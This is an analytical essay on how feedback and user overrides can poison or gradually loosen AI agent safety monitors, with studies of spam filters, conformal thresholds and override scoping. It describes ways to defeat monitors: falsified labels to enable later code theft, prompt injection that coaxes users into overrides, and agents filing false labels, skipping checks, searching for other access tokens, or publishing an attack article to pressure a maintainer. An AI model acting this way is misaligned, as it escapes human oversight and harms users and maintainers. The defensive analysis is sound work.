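Sixty false labels might have little effect on how a monitor treats common actions if it learns from millions of users. They could determine whether the monitor flags an action if a company trains it on its own employees' decisions, or if the action involves an internal tool that nobody else uses. An employee might falsify labels to avoid interruptions, or to teach the monitor to allow a later theft of source code.

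Suppose 30 honest labels say that a certain kind of upload is dangerous, and one employee adds 60 that say it is safe. Now 60 of the 90 labels, or 67%, say "safe". If the developer accepts at most three labels per person, the employee's share falls to 3 of 33, or 9%. But that result assumes that at least ten people supplied the honest labels:

| Situation | "Dangerous" labels | "Safe" labels | Share that say "safe" |
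|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| Cap of three, honest labels from 30 people | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| Cap of three, honest labels from four people | 12 | 3 | 20% |
| Cap of three, no honest labels | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The last row is the most realistic if the labels come only from overrides, because colleagues who accept a block leave no label. A cap works only if the developer also collects "dangerous" labels, for example by having reviewers check a sample of blocks.

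The cap also has to apply to each person rather than each account. With 30 honest labels and a limit of three per account, an attacker would need 11 accounts to win a majority. An outsider can open 11 accounts on a free service, and an employee may control several service accounts that run automated jobs. Grouping labels by network address helps find accounts with the same owner, but Securelist notes that an attacker can get around this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers with many addresses.

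A cap also discards some honest labels. If the engineer who runs a company's deployment system correctly reports the same mistake 60 times, the developer would ignore 57 of those reports. The developer loses little information if they all concern the same storage bucket, since one verified report would establish who owns it.

In a small company, requiring more people to agree on a label doesn't make it independent, because a team of six may share a deadline and a manager who wants the blocks to stop. Someone outside the team, with no stake in its work, should check the team's labels before they influence the monitor.

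Attenberg and colleagues tried to limit the damage by combining a shared spam filter with a personal one for each user, so the personal filter could absorb that user's unusual labels. They simulated attacks in which 20% or 40% of users labeled their mail at random. With enough memory, the combined filter clearly outperformed a single shared one. They argue that random labels are harder to handle than consistently false ones, which a personal filter could learn to reverse. But they did not test a coordinated campaign in which many accounts vote for the same message.

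### Giving more weight to trusted reporters

A developer can give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved correct. Spam filters have used this method on a large scale. Cloudmark built its commercial service around reporters' reputations. It says the service filters mail for some 180 million people and aims to identify a new spam attack from the first few reports.

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a detailed algorithm of this kind. Every user has a trust score between 0 and 1, and only users above a threshold count as trusted. The system groups nearly identical messages. When a trusted user reports a message as spam, the system adds that user's trust score to the total for the message's group. Once the total is high enough, the system treats the whole group as spam.

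The system then adjusts the scores. Users who were among the first to report confirmed spam gain trust, at most once per period, such as a day. Users who mark confirmed spam as "not spam" lose trust every time they do it:

after a correct report: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

after a false "not spam" report: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. Trust grows slowly when α is low and falls quickly when β is high. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9, a newcomer needs correct reports on 22 different days to become trusted. A single false report then cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.09, and recovering takes another 21 days of correct reports.

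Zheleva and colleagues simulated a service with 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious. The malicious users made up half of each day's reporters, and 70% of their reports were false. With the settings that made trust slow to gain and quick to lose, almost no malicious users became trusted, but 22% of honest users were also left out because they sometimes made mistakes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, every honest user became trusted, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious.

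An attacker can still earn trust first and abuse it later. When the simulated attackers reported correctly every time, they joined the trusted group, although they made up less than 20% of it when 15% of all accounts were malicious. An attacker's score falls only after a false report on a message that other trusted users have already identified as spam. An employee planning to steal source code could label actions honestly for months and need only a few false labels at the end.

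In Zheleva and colleagues' design, such an attacker gains little, because "not spam" reports can lower a user's trust but can never get a message delivered. The researchers thought a system for recognizing true "not spam" reports would be harder to build, because ordinary users rarely make them. Their data contained about 30,000 a day, compared with 1.5 million spam reports. An override is the agent monitor's equivalent of a "not spam" report, so a monitor that learns from overrides loses the protection of ignoring such reports when deciding what to allow, and it needs the system that is harder to build.

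Careless users can also earn high reputation scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, a user who overrode every block without looking would be right five times out of six. Suppose reviewers checked one override a day and updated the user's score with α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the values Zheleva and colleagues used on real spam reports. The user's score would average about 0.75, above the threshold of 0.3 in that experiment.

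A developer could instead judge users by how they respond to planted dangerous commands that can't run. This would catch someone who overrides everything, but a patient attacker would pass, so the developer still needs a fixed cap on labels from trusted users. Trust should also apply only to the kind of action on which the user earned it, since a good record on code formatting is weak evidence of good judgment on uploads. The developer should record who supplied each label, so that it can delete someone's labels and retrain the monitor if that person turns out to be malicious.

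### When the agent's reading material produces the label

An attacker may not need an account to falsify a label. Suppose an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". This is prompt injection, which Anthropic gives as an example of what auto mode should stop. If the monitor blocks the upload, the injected text might also direct the agent to tell the user that a faulty monitor has blocked a routine check and to ask for an override.

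If the user agrees, the label comes from a real person using their own account, so it would pass a cap on labels per account and a reputation check. If the same text appeared in a popular software package, it could mislead hundreds of users into submitting one label each. To the developer, it would look as if many people had independently judged the upload safe.

An agent may pressure a person even without injected text. Anthropic describes an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code change. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer to force a reversal. The person who decides whether a block was correct could face similar pressure.

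The agent might also file the label itself. If it can run the product's feedback command or write to the file where the product stores labels, an attacker can use injected text to instruct it to report a block as a false positive. An overeager agent might do so without an attacker, to finish its task. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent whose login failed searched configuration files for other access tokens. Such an agent could therefore file labels in a feedback system that accepts any valid token from the user's computer.

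Changing the monitor's rules would have a similar effect to filing false labels. Auto mode has a rule against agents modifying their own permission settings, but the classifier that enforces it sometimes misses dangerous actions. The operating system can prevent such changes more reliably by denying the agent write access to those settings. Any file the monitor reads as background, such as a list of trusted servers, needs the same protection.

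Labels can also be misattributed when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it does looks authorized by the user. To catch this, Anthropic's classifier checks the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results. A developer who collects labels from such sessions needs to record whether each "user message" came from a person. Otherwise, one agent's instruction could enter the training data as human consent to another agent's action.

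### Keeping the agent away from the labels

The safest rule is to accept a label only from an authenticated human action that the agent cannot perform or imitate. The monitor's own software, not the agent, should show the user the block, with the exact command and destination. The user should confirm with a login or key that the agent's process cannot read, and the confirmation should apply only to that command. If the agent controls the mouse and keyboard, a click doesn't prove that the user approved the command, so the user should confirm on a separate device.

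Authentication shows who gave a label, but not whether that person was deceived. The developer also needs to limit the hostile text that can reach the monitor and the agent. Auto mode keeps tool results and the agent's prose from its classifier. It also has a separate probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

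Anthropic tested other combinations of input. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on the set of overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the classifier's decisions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The combination Anthropic chose also has a disadvantage. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

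Removing the agent's prose and tool results from training records would stop hostile text from influencing the monitor directly, but it would not correct a false label the text had already produced. In the password example, the stripped record would show an agent sending passwords to an outside address and a user's override labeled "safe". Without the text that deceived the user, a monitor trained on the record could learn that such uploads are generally acceptable.

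The developer should therefore keep the full transcript for reviewers, even though the monitor never receives it. A reviewer who reads the file the agent read may recognize the attack and change the label to "dangerous". If the reviewer is a language model, the hostile text could mislead it too, so a person should make the final decision on overrides that followed an injection warning.

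## How repeated updates make a monitor more permissive

Wrong labels do more damage when a developer updates a monitor repeatedly, because each version determines which actions can produce labels for the next. Suppose a monitor blocks a routine upload, the user overrides the block, and the developer trains the next version to allow similar uploads. That version interrupts people less, but it also stops fewer dangerous uploads. Users rarely notice the ones it misses, so the next round of feedback again consists almost entirely of overrides, and the developer loosens the monitor further. Permissive drift is this gradual increase in what a monitor allows, caused by its own updates rather than by a decision to accept more risk.

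### A simple model of the loop

Suppose the monitor gives each action a danger score and blocks actions that score above a threshold. Each override of a false positive raises the threshold by one step, and each reported miss lowers it by one step. Let r be the share of false positives that users override and q the share of misses that someone reports. On average, the threshold stops moving when the two effects balance:

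r × false positives = q × misses

If users override half of all false positives (r = 0.5) and report 1% of misses (q = 0.01), the monitor settles at 50 misses per false positive. The equation does not include the harm a miss causes, so the ratio is the same whether a typical miss deletes a scratch file or a production database.

The earlier example had 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The first row below uses auto mode's published error rates, and the other two are invented to show the path to the balance point:

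| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Overrides | Reported misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 17 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Looser | 20 | 35 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Balance | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start, overrides outnumber reported misses by more than 1,000 to 1. The threshold's final level depends on how well the monitor separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. But because there are only 100 dangerous actions to miss, the threshold can't settle at a level that produces more than two false positives.

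The model is too optimistic because it leaves out users' overrides of correct blocks. The Korean emergency physicians overrode relevant drug alerts about 56% as often as irrelevant ones. If the same ratio held for agent users, they would override about 28% of correct blocks. A monitor that caught 50 dangerous actions would then receive 14 more overrides, compared with only 0.5 reported misses. The threshold would keep rising until the monitor caught only about 3 of the 100 dangerous actions.

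Unreported misses can loosen a monitor even if nobody overrides anything. Online conformal prediction adjusts a threshold after every case to hold the long-run error rate at a target. Suppose a developer used it to allow one miss per 100,000 actions and counted every unreported miss as a correct decision. If only 1% of misses are reported (q = 0.01), one reported miss per 100,000 actions means 100 actual misses, which is every dangerous action in the example.

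*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that an imbalance between the two kinds of wrong report pushes this method's threshold off target. In the paper's image classification test, random errors in the feedback made the system too cautious. Most outcomes were correct, so the errors mostly turned successes into reported failures. Unreported misses create the opposite imbalance, which pushes a monitor toward being too permissive.

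One proposed remedy is to ignore feedback that must be wrong because the threshold has moved beyond the range of possible scores. This would help an agent monitor only once it was blocking everything or nothing.

A monitor built on a language model may not have a single threshold that moves in equal steps. The threshold model therefore shows which way the feedback pushes, but not how fast a real monitor would drift.

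### Weighting by cost and reporting rate

A developer can make a reported miss count for more than an override. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, each reported miss could move the threshold 100 steps. The developer can also correct for missing reports by dividing each step by the probability that someone reports the error. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes this rule for systems that get feedback only some of the time. If people report 50% of false positives and 1% of misses, an override would count for 2 steps and a reported miss for 100.

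| Update rule | Steps per override | Steps per reported miss | Misses per false positive at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Weighted by cost | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Weighted by reporting rate | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Weighted by both | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

With both weights, the monitor settles at 100 false positives per miss, so the two kinds of error do equal total harm. The threshold with the least harm overall may be different, because it depends on how quickly each kind of error changes as the threshold moves.

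The correction requires knowing q. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses the same rule and assumes that the probability of feedback is known and above zero. A developer can count reported misses, but q also depends on the unreported ones, which reviewers can find only by checking thousands of allowed actions. If the developer assumes q is 0.01 when it is 0.001, the monitor settles at ten times as many misses per false positive as intended.

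The value of q also varies with the kind of harm, because people notice deletions sooner than leaks. Using a single average would make the monitor too strict about deletions and too lenient about leaks. If nobody ever reports a certain kind of harm, no weight can correct for it.

Large weights also make the monitor unstable. At auto mode's published error rates and q = 0.01, a reported miss would arrive about once every 590,000 actions, and the monitor would loosen steadily between reports. With both weights, each report would move the threshold as far as 5,000 overrides would, so a single mistaken or malicious report could cause many false positives.

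A developer could instead require more evidence before changing a monitor's behavior. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves an agent monitor's model unchanged and turns user-reported mistakes into written policies that the monitor consults. A broad policy takes effect only after about five reports support it, or about seven if one report contradicts it.

The researchers tested this in simulations on three sets of privacy and agent safety decisions, using the F1 score, which reflects both misses and false positives. The policies raised the score from 0.818 to 0.962. When they flipped 20% of the reports at random, the score was 0.917 with the evidence requirement and 0.854 without it.

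However, the simulated users reported every mistake, so r and q were both 1. In real use, five overrides could create a policy that allows some kind of upload, and few people would report the misses that should contradict it. Kim and colleagues let developers require stronger evidence for policies that allow actions than for policies that refuse them, but did not show how well this works.

### Users loosen their own settings

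Users also loosen the rules they control. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs shell commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed a command for launching Codex in its unrestricted "yolo" mode.

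The drift here is in rules that users write rather than in a trained monitor, but the incentives are similar. A new rule ends an interruption immediately, while any harm it permits may come much later or go unnoticed. The rising share doesn't prove that people are becoming less careful, because old rules stay in place and more users will have written at least one as time passes. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so not every rule users write weakens its classifier.

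Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more. According to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same period, the interruption rate rises from about 5% to 9%. Some of these users may have switched from checking each command to watching the overall work.

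### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores a model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

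OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured the same kind of reaction that the ratings had trained the model to produce. A monitor's developer would repeat this mistake by testing a more permissive version on a few users and counting their complaints. Complaints would fall whether the new version was better at recognizing harmless actions or just blocked less.

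OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase, and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be less useful for a monitor, since users can stay satisfied for months after a leak they never discover.

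The case involved a chatbot and a single update that combined several changes, so it can't show how much harm the ratings alone did. Anyone who used the model could also see the sycophancy, which helped OpenAI detect it within days. If a monitor began to miss dangerous actions more often, users would mostly find it more convenient.

### Evidence from retrained filters

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how an agent monitor changes when it is repeatedly updated on user overrides. The closest evidence is in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which trained an agent monitor on records of agents' actions paired with feedback. Training helped agents complete more legitimate tasks but also let slightly more attacks succeed on average. The untrained model had often rejected a whole plan because part of it was unsafe, while the trained one asked the agent to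 revise the plan. The feedback did not come from user overrides, but the result shows that training can make a monitor both more useful and more permissive.

A filter can also become more permissive when every label is correct. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the security company Sangfor uses to screen messages to and from chatbots. The original version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. In one test, the only new examples in the training data were those that the filter had got wrong or was unsure about, which were mostly harmless prompts:

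| Training | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| New examples it got wrong or was unsure about | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| The same, plus some it handled well | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Training on the difficult examples alone nearly eliminated the false positives but quadrupled the miss rate. Adding examples that the filter already handled well, especially harmful ones, kept misses low. Overrides are even more one-sided than the difficult examples because they include no "dangerous" labels. A developer who trains on overrides would therefore need to add dangerous actions that the monitor already blocks correctly.

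Sangfor's production filter did not show general drift over six updates between April and June 2026. Its F1 scores ended higher than they started on five of six public safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth. But F1 combines false positives and misses, so misses could have increased as false positives fell, with little change in the score.

Sangfor's process also differed from the override loop. Each update began with a type of threat that the filter had missed and Sangfor's security team had confirmed. Sangfor then trained a new model on all the examples it had kept from earlier rounds instead of adjusting the latest version. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step partly because it makes the loop harder to poison.

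Even harmless training data can break a safety classifier. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained several classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before this training and none afterward. Another classifier, WildGuard, went from 7 refusals to 1. After the training, Granite Guardian neither refused nor complied, so it had stopped working rather than simply becoming more permissive. The test was small and did not use labeled agent actions, but it shows that developers can't assume harmless data will preserve a monitor's ability to detect danger.

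### Telling drift from improvement

A monitor that blocks less after an update may be flagging less harmless text or missing more harmful text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a fixed collection of prompts with Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that its developers frequently retrain. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the prompts toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Without independent labels for the prompts, these figures can't show which explanation applies to Perspective.

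Suppose a developer has two candidates to replace the monitor in the 100,000-action example:

| | Current monitor | Improved version | Loosened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 400 | 200 | 210 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Total blocks | 483 | 283 | 283 |
| Misses | 17 | 17 | 27 |
| Reported misses if q = 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Both new versions make 283 blocks. With either one, users would override about 100 false positives, and the developer would probably see no reported misses. Only the number of dangerous actions each version misses shows that the first justifiably reduces false positives and the second has drifted.

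To measure how an update changed the monitor, the developer needs to run the old and new versions on the same actions, with adjudicated labels for both dangerous and harmless ones. Comparing block rates from month to month isn't enough, because users may have changed their tasks or a new agent may attempt fewer dangerous actions.

As with spam filters, reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the two versions disagree. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, proposes measuring how often the versions disagree and treats disagreement as a reason to inspect those cases, not as a failure. To detect drift, the developer should also count newly allowed and newly blocked actions separately. If the loosened version blocks nothing new, it allows 200 actions that the current monitor would block, including the 10 extra misses.

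Slow drift is harder to detect. In a test set of 52 cases, the size of Anthropic's set of overeager actions, a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate is about one more missed case, which a developer could easily dismiss as chance. Five such updates would raise the miss rate by ten points. The developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one.

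A monitor can start blocking many more or fewer actions even when a measure of how well it ranks them barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or the threshold. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet in all 18 cases, the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one changed by at most 0.0058.

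The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. A monitor can therefore drift in either direction even if nobody retrains it. To detect this, a developer has to measure error rates at the threshold the monitor uses.

Shire and Kim could restore the intended false positive rate by resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts. But a developer who added overridden actions to that set would loosen the monitor. Suppose the set contains 940 ordinary harmless actions and 60 overridden ones, all labeled "safe". About 9 of the ordinary actions and all 60 overridden ones score above the old threshold. To flag only 1% of the set, or 10 actions, the developer would have to raise the threshold until about 59 of these 69 actions fell below it.

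This would happen even if all 60 overrides were correct, because overridden actions have unusually high scores. Wrong labels could make the result much worse. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the reset classifier flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Giving a monitor more information can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence of fewer misses, but Anthropic did not report how the change affected false positives, so the classifier may also have become stricter about harmless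 actions.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through experience, notes that a measured improvement in the current version's detection does not show that the update's training examples were safe or predict how the update will affect later ones.

### Drift toward over-blocking

Developers can also make a monitor too strict after an incident. If an agent publishes a company's source code, people start looking for similar leaks, so q rises for that kind of action. The developer may respond by blocking every upload made with the same tool. Users then override more blocks or turn the monitor off, and if the developer trains on those overrides, the monitor loosens again. The monitor can cycle between sudden tightening and gradual loosening without getting better at recognizing dangerous uploads.

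Chatbots have shown sudden changes of this kind. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues regularly asked AI models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, perhaps because of concern over the conflict in Gaza. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion drugs. Dai and colleagues did not establish what caused either change.

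GPT-5 nevertheless refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. A system can thus become more permissive overall while becoming too strict about one subject, so a developer should track errors separately for each kind of action.

Sangfor reduced over-blocking when it updated its filter to catch requests for help with gambling. It paired harmful training examples with harmless ones on the same subject, such as content that discourages gambling, so that blocking every mention of gambling would count as an error in training. After the update, the filter caught 98.9% of harmful requests, up from 42.6%, and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 17.8%. After a leak, a monitor's developer could similarly add legitimate uploads made with the same tool to the training data, once reviewers had confirmed who owned each destination and whether the user was allowed to share the files.

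## Whether an override should change the monitor for one user or for everyone

A wrong override does less damage if it affects fewer later actions. A developer can apply an override to a single retry, to the rest of a session, to all of one user's work, to an organization, or to everyone who uses the monitor. Each wider scope exposes more people to the mistake, so it should require better evidence:

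| Scope | What a wrong override allows | Who may bear the harm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retry | One dangerous action | The user and anyone that action affects | The user's confirmation of the exact action |
| One session | Similar actions until the session ends | The same people, repeatedly | The user's confirmation of a specific kind of action and its destination |
| One user | Similar actions in all the user's later work | The user, colleagues and clients | A fact that someone can check, such as who owns a storage bucket |
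| One organization | Similar actions by every employee | The organization, its customers and its partners | An administrator's check of that fact and of who may authorize the action |
| All users | Similar actions everywhere | People who never saw the override and cannot undo it | Adjudicated labels from many organizations |

Narrowing an override's scope limits how often a mistake is repeated, but not how much harm it does each time. An employee who overrides a single block can still publish the employer's confidential code. The developer must also decide which blocks a user may override.

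### One retry or one session

Codex's override covers one retry. According to OpenAI, the user opens a list of up to ten recent denials and approves one. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context, not similar actions later. Codex adds a note of the approval to what Auto-review reads, and Auto-review then judges the action again. It can still deny the action if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

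Under the rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Auto-review treats an override as authorization rather than proof of safety. It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions when its policy permits them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. Auto-review denies critical-risk actions.

If a user responds to a block in Claude Code by stating what they want done, they have to be specific. To authorize a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, they have to ask the agent to force-push that branch, because a request to clean up the repository is not enough.

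Codex users can also approve a type of action for the rest of the session, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. This spares the user repeated questions, but the situation may change after the user answers. Suppose a user approves uploads at the start of a session, and an hour later the agent reads a file containing a prompt injection. The approval could then cover an upload the user never had in mind. A session approval is safer if it is limited to a named destination and expires when the agent receives an injection warning.

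### Settings for a user or an organization

Longer-lasting decisions can go into auto mode's description of trusted infrastructure. An entry listing a bucket as company-owned is more useful than a record of 20 overridden uploads, because an administrator can check whether the company owns the bucket.

Claude Code ignores such entries in a project's own settings files because those files are in the repository folder, where a downloaded project or a build step could add exceptions for itself. But the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, which can also come with a downloaded project. A developer could reduce this risk by letting project instructions make the monitor stricter but never more lenient.

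Users and administrators can also write rules for the classifier. Anthropic lists four levels, in order of precedence:

1. A hard deny blocks the action, whatever the user says. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, meaning the transfer of data to an untrusted destination.
2. A soft deny blocks destructive or risky actions, such as force-pushes and production deployments, unless an exception applies.
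3. An allow entry makes an exception to a soft deny.
4. A user's explicit request for the exact action overrides any remaining soft deny.

Claude Code combines the organization's entries with each developer's own. Developers can't delete an administrator's entries, but they can add exceptions to the soft ones. For example, if an administrator writes a soft deny against deployments to a payment server, a developer's allow entry for deployments made with a particular tool can override it. Anthropic describes the combination as "additive, not a hard policy boundary". For a firm limit, it recommends a deny rule in the organization's managed settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

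Even the hard deny on exfiltration depends on settings that users can change. Auto mode treats public sites for sharing text and code as external, but a developer can move one inside the boundary by naming it as trusted. Requests made during a session can't lift a hard deny, but a developer can remove the built-in rule, even through carelessness, by writing a new list of hard denies in a settings file and leaving out the placeholder that keeps the defaults.

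Codex resolves conflicts in the organization's favor. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require a prompt, but cannot allow one. If they conflict with a user's rules, the most restrictive decision applies. The organization's review policy also takes precedence over a user's local policy. But if Codex has no valid saved copy of the requirements stored in the cloud and cannot download them, it runs without them.

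Codex's approach is safer for limits that protect other people, because one employee's override can't weaken them. But an employee with a legitimate reason for an exception has to ask an administrator. If that takes days, people will look for ways around the monitor, so an organization that uses firm limits also needs someone to answer requests quickly.

### Evidence from personal spam filters

A single shared rule can't suit everyone when the right answer differs between users. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how often this happens in email. Hotmail asked more than 200,000 volunteers to label randomly selected messages they had received, at most one per day.

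Gray mail, which some recipients consider spam and others don't, made up between 8.1% and 21.2% of all messages. The lower figure counts only groups of nearly identical messages in which 20% to 80% of the labels were "spam". The higher figure treats every disagreement as a real difference in preference, although some were probably mistakes. Even a good filter will be wrong for some recipients of gray mail if it classifies every copy of a message the same way.

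Chang and colleagues kept one shared model of message content but gave each user a personal threshold, based on how much of their mail they considered spam. On mail from senders with a mixed record, this raised the share of spam caught from 38.2% to 60.8%, with false positives held at 10%. In a simulation where users reported only a fifth of the spam that reached them, the share rose from about 37% to 43%.

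The same problem can arise with agents. Suppose 100 companies use the same file-sharing service, and 90 have approved it for source code. If a shared monitor follows the majority, it will allow unauthorized uploads at the other 10. With a separate, verified record of what each company has approved, the monitor can decide correctly for all 100.

A personal threshold would be a poor solution for agents, however, because it applies to everything the user does. A developer who often overrides blocks on harmless test commands would also get a more lenient monitor for uploads and deletions. Any personal adjustment should apply only to the kind of action the user made decisions about.

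Cormack and Mojdeh tested a personal spam filter that learned from feedback. The filter could request the correct label for at most 1,000 of the 123,100 messages in a public collection. It missed 0.04% of spam, compared with 6.64% for a commercial filter at the same false positive rate.

They also ran the filter on one person's real mail for about nine months. It set aside 3,843 of 266,424 messages (1.4%) for the user to check. It missed 0.04% of spam, compared with 0.81% for a webmail provider's filter at the same false positive rate. At a lower false positive rate, it missed 0.65%, compared with 16.7% for SpamAssassin.

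None of the commercial or shared filters used feedback, so these tests can't separate the benefit of personalization from the benefit of the labels. The personal filter also selected messages with uncertain classifications for the user to label as "spam" or "not spam". Cormack and Mojdeh's design is therefore closer to a monitor that asks users a few well-chosen questions about both blocked and allowed actions than to one that learns from overrides.

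### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model could predict users' decisions about sharing personal data. They showed 205 people hypothetical tasks for an AI assistant, such as retrieving last year's tax details. For each piece of data, participants chose whether to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not need.

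The researchers built a predictor from the 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions of 181 participants. One part was a language model that read the user's earlier decisions and answers about their background and attitudes. The other was a recommender system that found users who had made similar decisions. The researchers tested each part on questions it had not seen, and then both together:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as "allow" |
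|---|---|---|
| Similar users' decisions | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| The user's own decisions and background | 84.4% | 17.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Adding other people's decisions improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it reduced wrong permissions. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of learning preferences without sharing decisions between users.

Giving the predictor the user's decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%, from 66.9% with no personal history. The lower figure is slightly worse than always predicting "allow", since about 69% of the decisions were permissions. When the predictor answered only the 25.9% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. A product could automate those cases and ask the user about the rest.

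The errors are more worrying than the overall accuracy suggests. The predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of the 2,319 cases where users had refused, or about 350 cases. The language model also tended to follow the recommender's advice when it was wrong, so a mistake common among similar users could lead the system to share the data of someone who would have refused.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user, and users often shared too much. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. A perfectly accurate predictor would repeat those choices. The tasks were imagined, so participants may have been more careless than they would be with their own tax records. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, and nobody seems to have run the same test on deletions or commands.

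### A monitor that revises its own checks

A monitor can also adapt by changing its stored instructions. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores safety checks for different kinds of action. Before an agent moves a file, for example, the monitor might check whether the move would overwrite another file.

When the agent proposes an action, a language model retrieves the checks stored for similar actions, then revises them, merges duplicates or adds new ones. A second copy of the model then carries out the checks, using tools where needed. It can delete a check it classifies as redundant, incorrect or an obstacle to a legitimate action. The monitor saves the revised checks for the next similar action.

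The researchers tested AGrail on agents that operated a computer, browsed websites and searched hospital records. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it blocked 4.4% of harmless actions on the computer. No prompt injections succeeded there, and at most 5% of the other attacks did. It did worse on websites with hidden malicious elements, where it blocked 13.3% of harmless actions and up to 28% of attacks succeeded.

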